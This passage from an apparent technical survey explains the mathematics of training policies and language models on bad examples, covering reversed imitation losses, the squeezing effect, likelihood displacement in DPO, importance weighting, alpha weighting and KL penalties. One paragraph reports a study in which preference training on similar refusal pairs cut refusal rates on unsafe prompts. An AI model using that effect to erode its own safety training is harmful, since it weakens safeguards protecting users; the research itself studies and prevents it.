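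U(s₁) > U(s₂) > … > U(sₙ)

A run of 100 states contains 4,950 ordered pairs that could be used for this. U only has to rank states in the same order as their true value, because choosing the action that leads to the best-ranked next state then gives the same policy as using the true value. That choice requires a model of what each action does. Without one, the learner has to estimate a score for each action from further data.

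This avoids much of the asymmetry between good and bad examples, because a demonstration that moves from better states to worse ones also shows which states to prefer. Sebag and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one, under assumptions they call mild. They report good results on balancing the bicycle and on two other standard control problems, mountain car and the swing-up pendulum.

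The method assumes that the engineer knows a good starting state and an easy way to make things worse from there. Random steering works for a balanced bicycle, but a robot that starts far from its goal may not get any further away by moving at random. The driver who swerves and recovers also breaks the assumption. If the engineer used the whole recording as a bad demonstration, the learner would rank the verge above the centre of the lane, because the car reached the verge before it returned to the centre. To prevent this, someone would again have to find a particular step, the one where the car began to turn back, and cut the recording there.

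*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar idea to locate errors. The method learns a score for each step of a solution to a school mathematics problem and treats the step where the score drops most from the previous step as the error.

### Worse than what?

Even when it is clear which step a person called bad, "bad" can mean different things depending on what that person considers normal. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog avoided it by a longer route, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route.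 After every move, the participant gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

MacGlashan and colleagues scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds it was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group, and in the third it was alright for every group. They looked at feedback on the first move of the third round, which was the same for everyone.

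| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the move when it was an improvement and to punish it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues model this with a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is again how good the action is, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the current policy would choose. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 while the policy nearly always picks the worst action, and about −1 once the policy has learned to pick the best.

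The advantage doesn't explain all of the experiment's results, though. It predicts feedback near zero when an alright dog repeats itself, but participants who saw this gave the most negative feedback of any group (the difference from the "good" group was not significant). Perhaps they were comparing the dog's behavior with the best route as well as with its own past, or punishing it for failing to improve.

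COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this model, uses each piece of feedback directly as the advantage. TAMER, the older algorithm they compared it with, treated feedback as an estimate of how good the action was. They first gave a robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, and later a single reward for doing the same. TAMER lowered its estimate to match the smaller reward, and the robot drove off. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay still. COACH also taught the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, but the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how the algorithm worked.

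Silence is also ambiguous. COACH makes no change when there is no feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues describe SABL, an algorithm by Loftin and others that estimates how often a trainer gives explicit praise or blame. Silence can then be informative. If a trainer praises 80% of good actions but punishes only 20% of bad ones, silence is four times as likely after a bad action as after a good one. However, trainers also give less feedback as learning goes on, either because good behaviour has become normal or because they are tired.

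### What a label has to record

A label is useful only if it identifies the step it refers to, which is harder with live feedback because people react late. MacGlashan and colleagues cite a delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a button press could refer to a decision made 6 to 24 steps earlier. They applied all feedback to the decision six steps back and, with decreasing strength, to the decisions before it. The strength halved in about half a second for ordinary praise and blame, and in nearly four minutes for a special strong reward. There was no equivalent for blame, which makes sense because success over a long sequence is much better evidence about the individual steps than failure is.

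The label also needs to show how bad the action was. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) limits feedback to −1, 0 or 1 and notes that this gives only the direction of the update. On that scale, a slow but safe route and a crash can both be labeled −1.

Finally, the engineer has to know what the trainer was comparing the action with. Suppose she has stored two labels for the earlier action worth 2, +1 from early in training and −1 from late. If she also recorded which version of the policy the trainer was watching each time, she can estimate V for each version (about 1 and 3) and add it to the label, which gives 2 both times. Without that record, the two labels cancel out.

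## What happens if the imitation loss is simply reversed?

Even when a label is correct and refers to the right step, the engineer has to decide what training should do with a bad action. The obvious choice is to reverse the sign of the usual loss, but this removes the natural stopping point that the loss has at the demonstrated action.

### Continuous actions

With squared error, the loss on one example is f·(a − μ)², where a is the recorded action, μ is the policy's output in that state and f is the feedback. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the output to

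μ + 2ηf·(a − μ)

If f is 1, each step closes a fraction 2η of the gap between the output and a, so the steps get smaller as the output approaches a. If f is −1, each step widens the gap by the same fraction. The distance from the bad action then grows exponentially, by a factor of 1 + 2η per step, and the steps get larger as the output moves away.

In the earlier example from Beck and colleagues, the bad action is −1, the best action is 1 and the output starts at −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the distance from −1 grows by 20% per step. The output moves to −2.2, −2.44 and −2.73, and reaches about −7.2 after ten steps. Each step lowers the loss but makes the steering worse.

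Starting on the correct side of the bad action only helps for a while. From −0.9, the output moves right, passes the best action on the 17th step and keeps going. If the output is exactly −1, the bad action itself, it doesn't move, because the slope of the squared error is zero there. The correction grows with distance from the bad action, so a policy that makes the mistake gets a smaller correction than one that is already far from it.

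A real steering wheel can't turn to −7. Beck and colleagues passed their network's output through a tanh function, which limits it to between −1 and 1, where 1 means 50 degrees. The value before tanh can still grow without limit, which leaves the car at full steering lock. The direction depends on which side of the bad angle the output started. If the bad angle is 0.3, an output of 0.29 goes to full left and one of 0.31 goes to full right.

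Once the output reaches full lock, it's also hard to bring back. The slope of tanh at an output μ is 1 − μ², so at 0.99 the tanh shrinks the gradient from a good example to about 2% of what it would otherwise be. Good examples in the same or similar states can prevent the drift to full lock if they outweigh the bad one, and alpha, the weight on negative examples, adjusts that balance.

### Discrete actions

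A policy that chooses between words, or other discrete actions, first computes a score z for each action. It then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

πᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The ordinary loss on an action b is −log π_b, so the reversed loss is

log π_b = z_b − log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The slope of this is 1 − π_b with respect to the bad action's own score, and −πᵢ with respect to any other score. One step of gradient descent therefore does two things:

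- the bad action's score falls by η(1 − π_b)
- every other score rises by η·πᵢ

Each rise is proportional to the action's existing probability, so the most probable action gets the largest one. Suppose three actions have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the third is bad, and η is 1.

| Action | Probability before | Change in score | Factor, exp(change) | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | +0.6 | 1.82 | 0.71 |
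| Second | 0.3 | +0.3 | 1.35 | 0.26 |
| Third (bad) | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

Multiplying the old probabilities by the factors gives 1.09, 0.40 and 0.04. These add up to 1.54, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The second action's score rose, but its factor of 1.35 is below 1.54, so it lost probability even though nobody had marked it as bad.

If the three probabilities are the learner's beliefs about which action is right, then ruling out the third action should instead leave the first two at 0.67 and 0.33, so the second action's probability should rise. Repeating the step makes the error worse. After five passes over the same bad example, the first action has a probability of 0.98 and the second has about 0.02. If the second action was the right one, training on a correct label has nearly eliminated it.

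The damage depends on how likely the bad action was to begin with. For a small learning rate, an action i gains probability only if πᵢ is larger than

(the sum of πⱼ² over all actions except b) − π_b(1 − π_b)

In the example this threshold is 0.36, so the second action, at 0.3, loses probability. If the first action is the bad one instead, the threshold is −0.14, and both of the others gain. A step with η = 1 then gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. Pushing down an action frees a lot of probability for the others if the policy often takes it, but almost none if the policy hardly ever does, in which case the favourite's gain has to come partly from the remaining actions.

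The reversed loss also keeps pushing a bad action's score down after the action has become rare. A good action's score rises by η(1 − π) at each step, which shrinks to zero as the action's probability approaches 1. A bad action's score falls by the same amount, which grows to nearly η as its probability approaches 0. The reversed loss has no lower limit, because each tenfold cut in the bad action's probability lowers it by another 2.3, whether the cut is from 10% to 1% or from one in a billion to one in ten billion. Since all the actions and states share the network's weights, training can go on lowering the total loss while the policy gets worse on the good examples. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes more generally that gradient descent on a well-defined loss has established convergence guarantees, whereas many methods that push away from an example simply flip the sign of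 the learning rate.

### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this shift of probability towards the most likely other action the squeezing effect. They prove that in a single softmax layer, a reversed step always lowers the bad action's probability and raises that of the most likely other action. Whether each remaining action becomes more or less likely depends on the starting probabilities.

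They illustrated this with a small 50-class classifier. When every class started with a probability of about 0.02, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the others. They then gave the classifier high confidence in classes 5 to 11. Pushing down class 11, the most likely class, moved its probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and hardly changed the rest. Pushing down class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, raised class 11 a lot and lowered every other class, including 6, 9 and 10.

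The evidence from language models comes mostly from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Let g be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and let g_ref be the same difference under a fixed reference policy. The DPO loss is

−log σ(β·(g − g_ref))

where σ is the sigmoid function and β is a positive constant. Only the gap matters, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely. If both start with a log-probability of −100 and end at −120 and −150, the gap has grown by 30 and the loss is lower. DPO is milder than plain reversal, because its push on the rejected answer is the reversed-loss push multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the gap widens.

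Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on small models, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from each of two public collections. The training was off-policy because the answers came from sources other than the models being trained. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked answers outside the training pairs, such as rephrasings, answers to other questions and random sentences. During training, all of these became less likely, and eventually so did the preferred answers.

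The missing probability had gone to the words that the model already ranked first. Ren and Sutherland took the model's most likely next word at each position in the preferred answer and added up the log-probabilities. Over eight epochs the total rose from −113 to −63, a bigger rise than ordinary imitation training had produced for the preferred answers themselves (−130 to −90). The most likely words don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability may be why over-trained models repeat phrases.

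If unlikely negatives are the problem, making them more likely before training against them should help. Ren and Sutherland tried this by adding the rejected answers to the imitation training that comes before DPO. They compared the resulting model with one that had imitated only the preferred answers, using two language models to judge responses to 1,000 test questions.

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate, judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
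|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The model that had imitated the rejected answers was slightly worse before DPO and better after it, and its probabilities were less concentrated on the words it rated most likely. This supports the explanation but doesn't fully isolate the cause, because the model was also trained on twice as many answers in the first stage. Ren and Sutherland note that many of the rejected answers were reasonable, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training data.

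Later work has found squeezing in other settings. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies models that take images as well as text and traces the squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model can already tell apart from the preferred ones. DPO's shrinking factor is often too large to suppress the push from these answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that softening the push on the rejected answer markedly reduces squeezing.

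Pushing a model away from bad answers may also help it generalise. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits DPO into its positive and negative halves and measures how each one changes the model. Early in training the negative half mostly restrains the positive one, but later it influences how the model answers prompts unlike those in the training data. The paper suggests that this may be part of the reason DPO generalises better than imitation alone.

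### Likelihood displacement

The softmax calculation can't fully explain what happens in DPO. If both answers are single words that follow the same prompt, every other word's score stays the same, because the push toward the preferred word lowers it by η·πᵢ and the push away from the rejected word raises it by the same amount. The preferred word's score rises by η and the rejected word's falls by η, so the preferred word should become more likely.

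Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, tested almost exactly this case and found the opposite. They asked each model to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. They first trained the models by imitation to give the preferred word, then trained them with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the preferred word's probability before DPO and after its largest fall, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

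| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Preferred word's probability | Some of the words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and a variant of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", and variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
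| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", and variants of "sure" |

Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. It is harmless if the probability moves to an equally good answer, such as from "Yes" to "yes". But when the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings, much of the probability often went to words with the opposite meaning.

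Unlike in the softmax calculation, a language model can't adjust each word's score separately. It turns the text so far into a vector, and a word's score is the inner product of that vector with the word's own vector. As a great simplification, suppose these vectors are single numbers, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −3. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text's number in the direction of (−1) − (−3) = +2. If it moves by 2 and the words' numbers stay fixed, the score of "Never" falls by 6, "No" falls by 2 and "Yes" rises by 2. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened by 4, as intended, but the model is now more likely to answer "Yes".

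The more similar a pair is, the more its shared features cancel, and what remains may point in an unrelated direction. For longer answers, Razin and colleagues compute a similarity score from the model's internal vectors at each position in the two answers. They trained on groups of 512 pairs chosen by this score, and the higher the score, the more log-probability the preferred answers lost. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict this drop.

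This can partly undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two models each write two answers to each unsafe prompt, then used DPO to train them to prefer refusals. The models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, and training pushed the model away from one of them. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts not used in training. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised the refusal rates instead. Adding an ordinary imitation loss on the preferred answers also prevented the fall, but raised refusals by less.

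The result complicates the earlier idea that a failure is easiest to learn from when it closely resembles a success. If training pushes against the whole failed answer, it also pushes against most of what that answer shares with the successful one.

Preferred answers should be expected to lose some likelihood even when nothing has gone wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* summarises an argument that DPO inevitably makes them less likely, because their average change in log-probability is minus a KL divergence, and a KL divergence is never negative. Strictly, the argument holds only if the preferred answers are typical samples from the reference policy, which is roughly true if that policy has just learned to imitate them. A drop in their likelihood is therefore weak evidence of harm until someone checks which answers became more likely.

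### Stored and freshly sampled mistakes

As a bad action becomes less likely, it appears less often in fresh on-policy samples but just as often in a fixed recording. Under the softmax step, if the action has probability π_b, penalizing it lowers its score by η·π_b(1 − π_b) on average per fresh sample, and by η(1 − π_b) per pass over a stored example. At a probability of 0.1, the score falls by 0.09η and 0.9η respectively. At 0.001, it falls by about 0.001η and 0.999η. With fresh sampling, the push therefore fades as the action becomes rare, and it is strong only while the policy still takes the action often, when the squeezing effect is mild.

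Fresh samples can also supply the direction that a single bad example lacks. In the earlier example, the policy's output is −2 and the best action is 1. Suppose the policy now tries actions at random around −2, and the reward for an action is minus its distance from 1. Each sample pushes the output in proportion to its reward times its offset from −2. An action of −2.5 has a reward of −3.5 and pushes the output right by 1.75, while an action of −1.5 has a reward of −2.5 and pushes it left by 1.25. Both actions are bad, but the worse one pushes harder, so the net push is 0.5 to the right, towards the best action. The stored example supplies only the action −1, which pushes the output left every time.

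In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) trained a language model without this protection. They had Llama 3 8B write 16 answers to each of 7,473 school mathematics problems and gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was right and −1 if wrong. They then trained the model on these stored answers with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that multiplies the log-likelihood loss by the reward. The model improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its answers were so degenerate that they didn't state a result in the required form.

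Only about a third of the stored answers were wrong, and the model went through the data once, so an example doesn't have to be repeated many times to cause a collapse. Similar answers from the old policy keep arriving after the new policy has moved away from them, and each one pushes the new policy further away.

On-policy training doesn't remove the problem entirely, partly because few systems are strictly on-policy. Le Roux and colleagues point out that large training systems often generate answers in a separate process, so the data lag behind the model. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds that in GRPO, the method that VPPO modifies, pushing the model away from wrong answers can leave the right ones only marginally more likely than before, or less likely. The paper calls this lazy likelihood displacement.

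*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives two conditions that make this worse in models that call a search tool while answering. The wrong answer may already be unlikely, as in the squeezing effect, or it may resemble a right answer, as in Razin and colleagues' refusals.

Sampling only a few answers may add to the problem. *ANCORA* (2026) considers an idealised case with M possible answers, of which one is right. If training could use all of them, it would push down each wrong answer with weight 1/M. With a sample of N answers, it pushes down each wrong answer in the sample with weight 1/N. For 1,000 possible answers and a sample of eight, that weight is 125 times as large, and training suppresses the particular mistakes it sampled rather than wrong answers in general.

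### Importance weighting

The usual correction for off-policy data is importance weighting, which multiplies each example's push by

π(a | s) / q(a | s)

where q is the probability that the source of the data gave to the action. This makes the average push on stored data equal to the on-policy one, provided that the source had some chance of taking every action the policy might take. A bad action that has become unlikely under the policy gets a weight near zero, so the push fades as it should.

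But importance weighting also gives a weight near zero to a good action that the policy hardly ever takes, although that's the action the policy most needs to learn. With a Gaussian policy, the probability falls much faster with distance from the policy's output than the squared error grows. If the standard deviation is 0.2, a good action one unit away gets about 1/268,000 of the weight it would have if the policy already chose it. Beck and colleagues rejected importance weighting partly for this reason. They also cite an earlier study by Gao and others of learning from demonstrations, in which importance weighting consistently reduced performance.

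Long sequences also increase the variance of the weights, because the weight for a whole answer is the product of the weights for its words. If the new policy makes every word of a 200-word answer 5% more likely than the old one did, the answer's weight is about 17,000; if 5% less likely, it is about 0.00004. A few examples can then dominate training, and a single wrong answer with a very large weight can do a lot of damage.

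In Le Roux and colleagues' experiments, plain importance weighting did well under the default settings, which limited the size of each update, but the updates still grew as the policy moved away from the data. When the researchers raised the share of wrong answers to 60% and made the limit 100 times looser, importance weighting left the model worse than before training, with 31% bad reasoning, up from 12%. Capping the weights reduces the variance, but the model still learns slowly from good answers with small weights.

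A more basic obstacle for the recorded driver is that the formula requires q, the probability that the driver would have chosen each angle, but a recording contains only the angle they chose. Even with the correct q, the weight can only shrink the push from the bad action at −1. The policy would then stay near −2, because nothing in the data shows that it should have steered the other way.

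## What does multiplying the negative examples by alpha change?

Beck and colleagues weaken the push from bad actions without needing the driver's probabilities, by multiplying the feedback on every bad action by the same number, alpha. They write the rule as

f := max(f, alpha·f)

For alpha between 0 and 1, the rule changes only negative feedback. If alpha is 0.25 and the feedback f is −0.8, the result is the larger of −0.8 and −0.2, which is −0.2. If f is 0.8, the result is the larger of 0.8 and 0.2, so the good example keeps its full weight.

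At alpha = 1, the feedback stays as the labeller gave it. The policy learns only from the good actions when alpha = 0, but those with higher feedback still count for more, which differs from ordinary behavioural cloning. To recover ordinary cloning, Beck and colleagues replace each feedback value with its sign, so that every good example has weight 1. They do this before applying alpha, because taking the sign afterwards would turn a scaled value such as −0.2 back into −1.

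Beck and colleagues allow any alpha from 0 upwards, but an alpha above 1 lowers the weight of bad examples relative to good ones instead of raising it. Their formula takes the larger of f and alpha times f. If alpha is 2, a bad example with an f of −0.8 stays at −0.8, because −1.6 is smaller, while a good example with an f of 0.8 doubles to 1.6. The bad example then has half the weight of the good one instead of twice. This didn't affect the driving study, which used no alpha above 1. Multiplying f by alpha only when f is negative fixes the problem, because alpha is then always the weight of a bad example relative to a good one with equally strong feedback.

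Beck and colleagues interpret the size of f as certainty because it takes the place of 1/2σ² in the Gaussian version of the loss. On that interpretation, an alpha of 0.25 doubles σ for every bad example, so the engineer trusts the marks on bad actions less than those on good actions.

### The best output under squared error

How large alpha can be depends on how much good and bad feedback there is in the same state. Let P be the total feedback on the good examples in one state, and m₊ their average action, weighted by feedback. Let N and m₋ be the same quantities for the bad examples, with N counted as a positive number. If the policy's output is μ, the loss in that state is

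P(μ − m₊)² − alpha·N(μ − m₋)² + a constant

Beck and colleagues don't solve for the best μ, but it takes one step. Setting the slope to zero gives

μ = m₊ + [alpha·N / (P − alpha·N)]·(m₊ − m₋)

When alpha is below P/N, the loss is lowest if the output is the average good action shifted further away from the average bad one. When alpha is above P/N, the loss curve opens downwards, and the loss keeps falling as the output moves away from the curve's peak.

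Suppose a state has three good examples at a steering angle of 0 and four bad ones at 0.2, all with feedback of size 1. Then P/N is 0.75.

| Alpha | Best output | Distance from the good angle, in multiples of the gap between good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 2 |
| 0.7 | −2.8 | 14 |
| 0.75 or more | none | no limit |

The output becomes useless before alpha reaches the threshold. A steering wheel that turns only from −1 to 1 is already at full lock when alpha is 0.625. At alpha = 1, with no correction for the number of mistakes, the formula gives 0.8, which is now the highest point of the loss. Any output below 0.8 drifts left until it reaches full lock, although the car went straight in all three good examples in that state. Beck and colleagues describe such a regression as "overwhelmed" by the negative examples, and they introduced alpha partly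 in case they collected too many.

A small enough alpha prevents this, but it still pushes the policy away from the bad action, which may be the wrong direction. If the best angle is −0.1, because the driver turned a little too gently in the good examples, an alpha of 0.25 gives the right output. Any alpha above zero makes the steering worse if the best angle is 0, as in the good examples, or 0.05, which is between the good and bad examples. The engineer can't tell from the marks alone which of these angles is best.

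The size of the shift is also questionable, because it is proportional to the gap between the good and bad actions. If the four mistakes had been at 0.8 instead of 0.2, an alpha of 0.25 would have moved the best output to −0.4 instead of −0.1. Large mistakes therefore have the most influence, although they probably provide the least information about small corrections. With a robot arm, the same formula applies to every joint. If the good and bad actions differ in the elbow and the wrist, but only the elbow caused the failure, training shifts the wrist's output too.

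### One alpha for many states

P/N varies from state to state, but alpha is usually the same everywhere. Suppose a recording has 900 good examples and 100 bad ones, so P/N is 9 overall. In the frames where the car points at the verge, there might be only 10 good examples and 50 bad ones, so P/N is 0.2. An alpha of 1 looks safe for the whole recording but is five times too large in those frames, which are the ones the engineer collected the mistakes for.

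With camera images, the same state hardly ever occurs twice, so a bad example may have no good example in exactly the same state. P is then zero, and no alpha above zero gives a finite answer for that state alone. In practice, the output stays finite because a network tends to give similar outputs for similar images, so good examples in nearby frames also influence it. Beck and colleagues suggest strengthening this effect by penalising the network when its outputs differ too much between similar states, such as consecutive frames.

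The choice of loss also affects what alpha does below the threshold. In an appendix, Beck and colleagues propose multiplying the feedback by the plain distance |a − μ| instead of its square. They note that if the good examples in a state outweigh the bad ones, the best output is then always within the range of the good examples. With alpha included, this again requires alpha to be below P/N. In the steering example, the best output stays at 0 for any alpha below 0.75. If the three good examples had instead been at −0.1, 0 and 0.1, an alpha of 0.5 would have moved the best output from 0 to −0.1, and a larger alpha still below 0.75 could not have moved it further. Keeping the output within this range makes the loss safer, but it means bad examples can only help choose among the good ones, and can't correct good examples that all err in the same direction.

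### Discrete actions

With discrete actions, the total amount of good feedback isn't enough to guarantee a best policy, because each action needs enough good feedback of its own. Let pᵢ be the total weight of good examples of action i in a state, and nᵢ the total weight of bad ones. Training with the log-likelihood loss maximises

the sum of (pᵢ − alpha·nᵢ)·log πᵢ over all actions

If every coefficient pᵢ − alpha·nᵢ is positive, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to its coefficient. Ordinary cloning copies each action's frequency in the data, while this method first subtracts alpha times the action's frequency among the bad examples.

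Suppose the first action has six good examples and one bad, the second has three good and two bad, and the third has one of each.

| Alpha | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Above 1 | no maximum | | |

When alpha is above 1, the third action's coefficient is negative, so training can increase the sum forever by making that action less likely. The sum therefore has no maximum well before alpha reaches the overall P/N of 10/4, or 2.5.

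An action that appears only as a mistake has a negative coefficient for any alpha above zero. An alpha of 0.01 makes the push away from that action a hundred times weaker but never stops it. Nearly every wrong answer stored from a language model appears only as a mistake, because a model rarely writes the same long answer twice. Le Roux and colleagues prove more generally that the objective has no upper limit if the weight on stored failures stays above some fixed positive level however unlikely those failures become.

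The lack of a maximum isn't always a disaster for the policy, though. A single gradient step changes the score of action i by

η·[(pᵢ − alpha·nᵢ) − πᵢ·(P − alpha·N)]

where P and N are now totals over all the actions in the state. If P − alpha·N is positive, the last term holds back actions that have become too probable. Suppose there are six good examples of the first action, three good examples of the second and one bad example of the third, with alpha = 1. The third action's probability falls towards zero and the other two settle at about 0.69 and 0.31, which is close to the 0.67 and 0.33 that cloning the good examples would give. But if there are twelve bad examples of the third action, P − alpha·N is −3. The last term then adds most to the scores of actions that are already likely, which is the squeezing effect from before. The first action's probability goes to 1, and the second action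 disappears despite its three good examples.

P/N therefore still matters when actions are discrete. When alpha is below P/N, the good examples can keep the rest of the policy roughly unchanged while the probability of the bad action goes to zero. However, this calculation gives every action in every state its own score. In a real network, pushing one score without limit can also change the policy in other states.

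Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, give another reason why the push never ends. They study a broad class of off-policy updates for language models and ask when training that has reached the best policy would stay there. Without a penalty for leaving a reference policy, it stays only if the weights on stored answers are proportional to the importance weights at the best policy, except for answers that the update ignores anyway. The best policy gives failed answers a probability of zero, so their weights would have to be zero too, and a constant alpha above zero doesn't meet this condition.

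### Adding a reference policy

One way to restore a maximum is to penalise the policy for leaving a fixed reference policy, by subtracting β·KL(ref ‖ π) from what training maximises. The KL divergence here is the sum of refᵢ·log(refᵢ/πᵢ), in which only −refᵢ·log πᵢ depends on the policy. Subtracting β times the divergence therefore adds β·refᵢ to each coefficient, making it

pᵢ − alpha·nᵢ + β·refᵢ

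This helps with the earlier squeezing example, in which three actions start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the third is bad. If those probabilities are the reference, there is one bad example, and alpha is 1, the coefficients are 0.6β, 0.3β and 0.1β − 1.

| β | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no maximum | | |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

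The first action stays twice as likely as the second whenever the objective has a maximum, so the penalty prevents the squeezing. With β = 10, the policy is exactly the reference with the bad action removed. Halving alpha would halve the β needed to get this policy, because only the ratio of the two matters when there are no good examples.

In *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) derive this penalty differently. They start from an ideal update in which the new policy gives each action its reference probability multiplied by its chance of success, rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. Writing the chance of success as one minus the chance of failure splits the update into two parts, one that imitates the reference and one that pushes away from failures. The first part is the KL penalty. Their method, PMPO, combines it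 with an ordinary imitation term for good examples.

In this derivation, the correct β for training on failures alone is 1/Z, where Z is the probability that the reference gives to bad actions. In the three-action example Z is 0.1, so β is 10, as in the table. Since Z differs between states, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace 1/Z with a constant that the engineer tunes. In most of their experiments they labelled half of each group of samples as bad, which makes 1/Z equal to 2. They also usually set the constant to 2 when training on failures alone.

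The penalty is much less practical for stored mistakes that have low probability under the reference. If the reference gives the bad action a probability of 0.001, one bad example with alpha = 1 requires a β of at least 1,000. A single good example adds only 1 to its action's coefficient, so it would have almost no influence. When the failures are sampled from the reference itself, rare mistakes are also rare in the data, and a moderate β can be enough.

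The order of the two policies in the KL divergence also matters. Many methods for language models, including GRPO, penalise KL(π ‖ ref) instead. For the three actions above, a policy that never takes the third action can have a KL(π ‖ ref) of only log(1/0.9), or about 0.105. Because this penalty stays finite while the reversed loss on a stored example can fall without limit, no value of β can restore a maximum.

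Abdolmaleki and colleagues also recommend calculating the penalty exactly where possible, which for a language model means comparing the two policies over the whole vocabulary at each word. If an engineer instead estimated it only from stored training answers that came from the reference, the estimate would add the same positive weight to every stored answer, including the wrong ones. For example, adding 0.5 to good answers with weight 1 and bad answers with weight −1 gives 1.5 and −0.5, which is the same as reducing alpha to a third. The estimated penalty also wouldn't directly protect alternatives that nobody sampled.

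### Converting other papers' factors

Researchers use several other factors to balance good and bad examples. Dividing the weight on a bad example by the weight on a good one converts each of these factors to alpha.

| Factor | Weight on a good example | Weight on a bad example | Alpha | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMPO's a, with equally many good and bad examples | a | 1 − a | (1 − a)/a | a = 0.5 gives 1 |
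| λ in Weighted-REINFORCE | λ | 1 | 1/λ | λ = 0.1 gives 10 |
| Baseline V, rewards 0 and 1 | 1 − V | V | V/(1 − V) | V = 0.25 gives 0.33 |
| Baseline c, rewards −1 and 1 | 1 − c | 1 + c | (1 + c)/(1 − c) | c = −0.5 gives 0.33 |

The alphas in the table are simple arithmetic on the papers' formulas, and they are only comparable with some care.

PMPO multiplies a and 1 − a by averages over the good and bad sets, not by totals. If the examples within each set count equally, a = 0.5 therefore always makes alpha equal to P/N. With 100 good examples and 400 bad ones, for instance, each bad example gets a quarter of the weight of a good one, so alpha is 0.25 instead of 1. This may partly explain why PMPO needs its penalty. Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that β had to be larger than 1 − a for language models to learn stably from failures alone. The coefficients from the failures add up to −(1 −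 a) and those from the penalty add up to β, so the combined coefficients can't all be positive if β is smaller than 1 − a.

The λ comes from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which reduces the weight on correct answers to 0.1. *ResRL* (2026) keeps the same factor on positive examples as a weak safeguard against collapse, but varies the weight on negative examples from word to word, so it has no single alpha.

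An alpha of 10 would be far above P/N for most fixed recordings, but Zhu and colleagues train on fresh samples. Suppose the current policy answers a problem correctly with probability R. The average weighted reward is then

R − alpha·(1 − R) = (1 + alpha)·R − alpha

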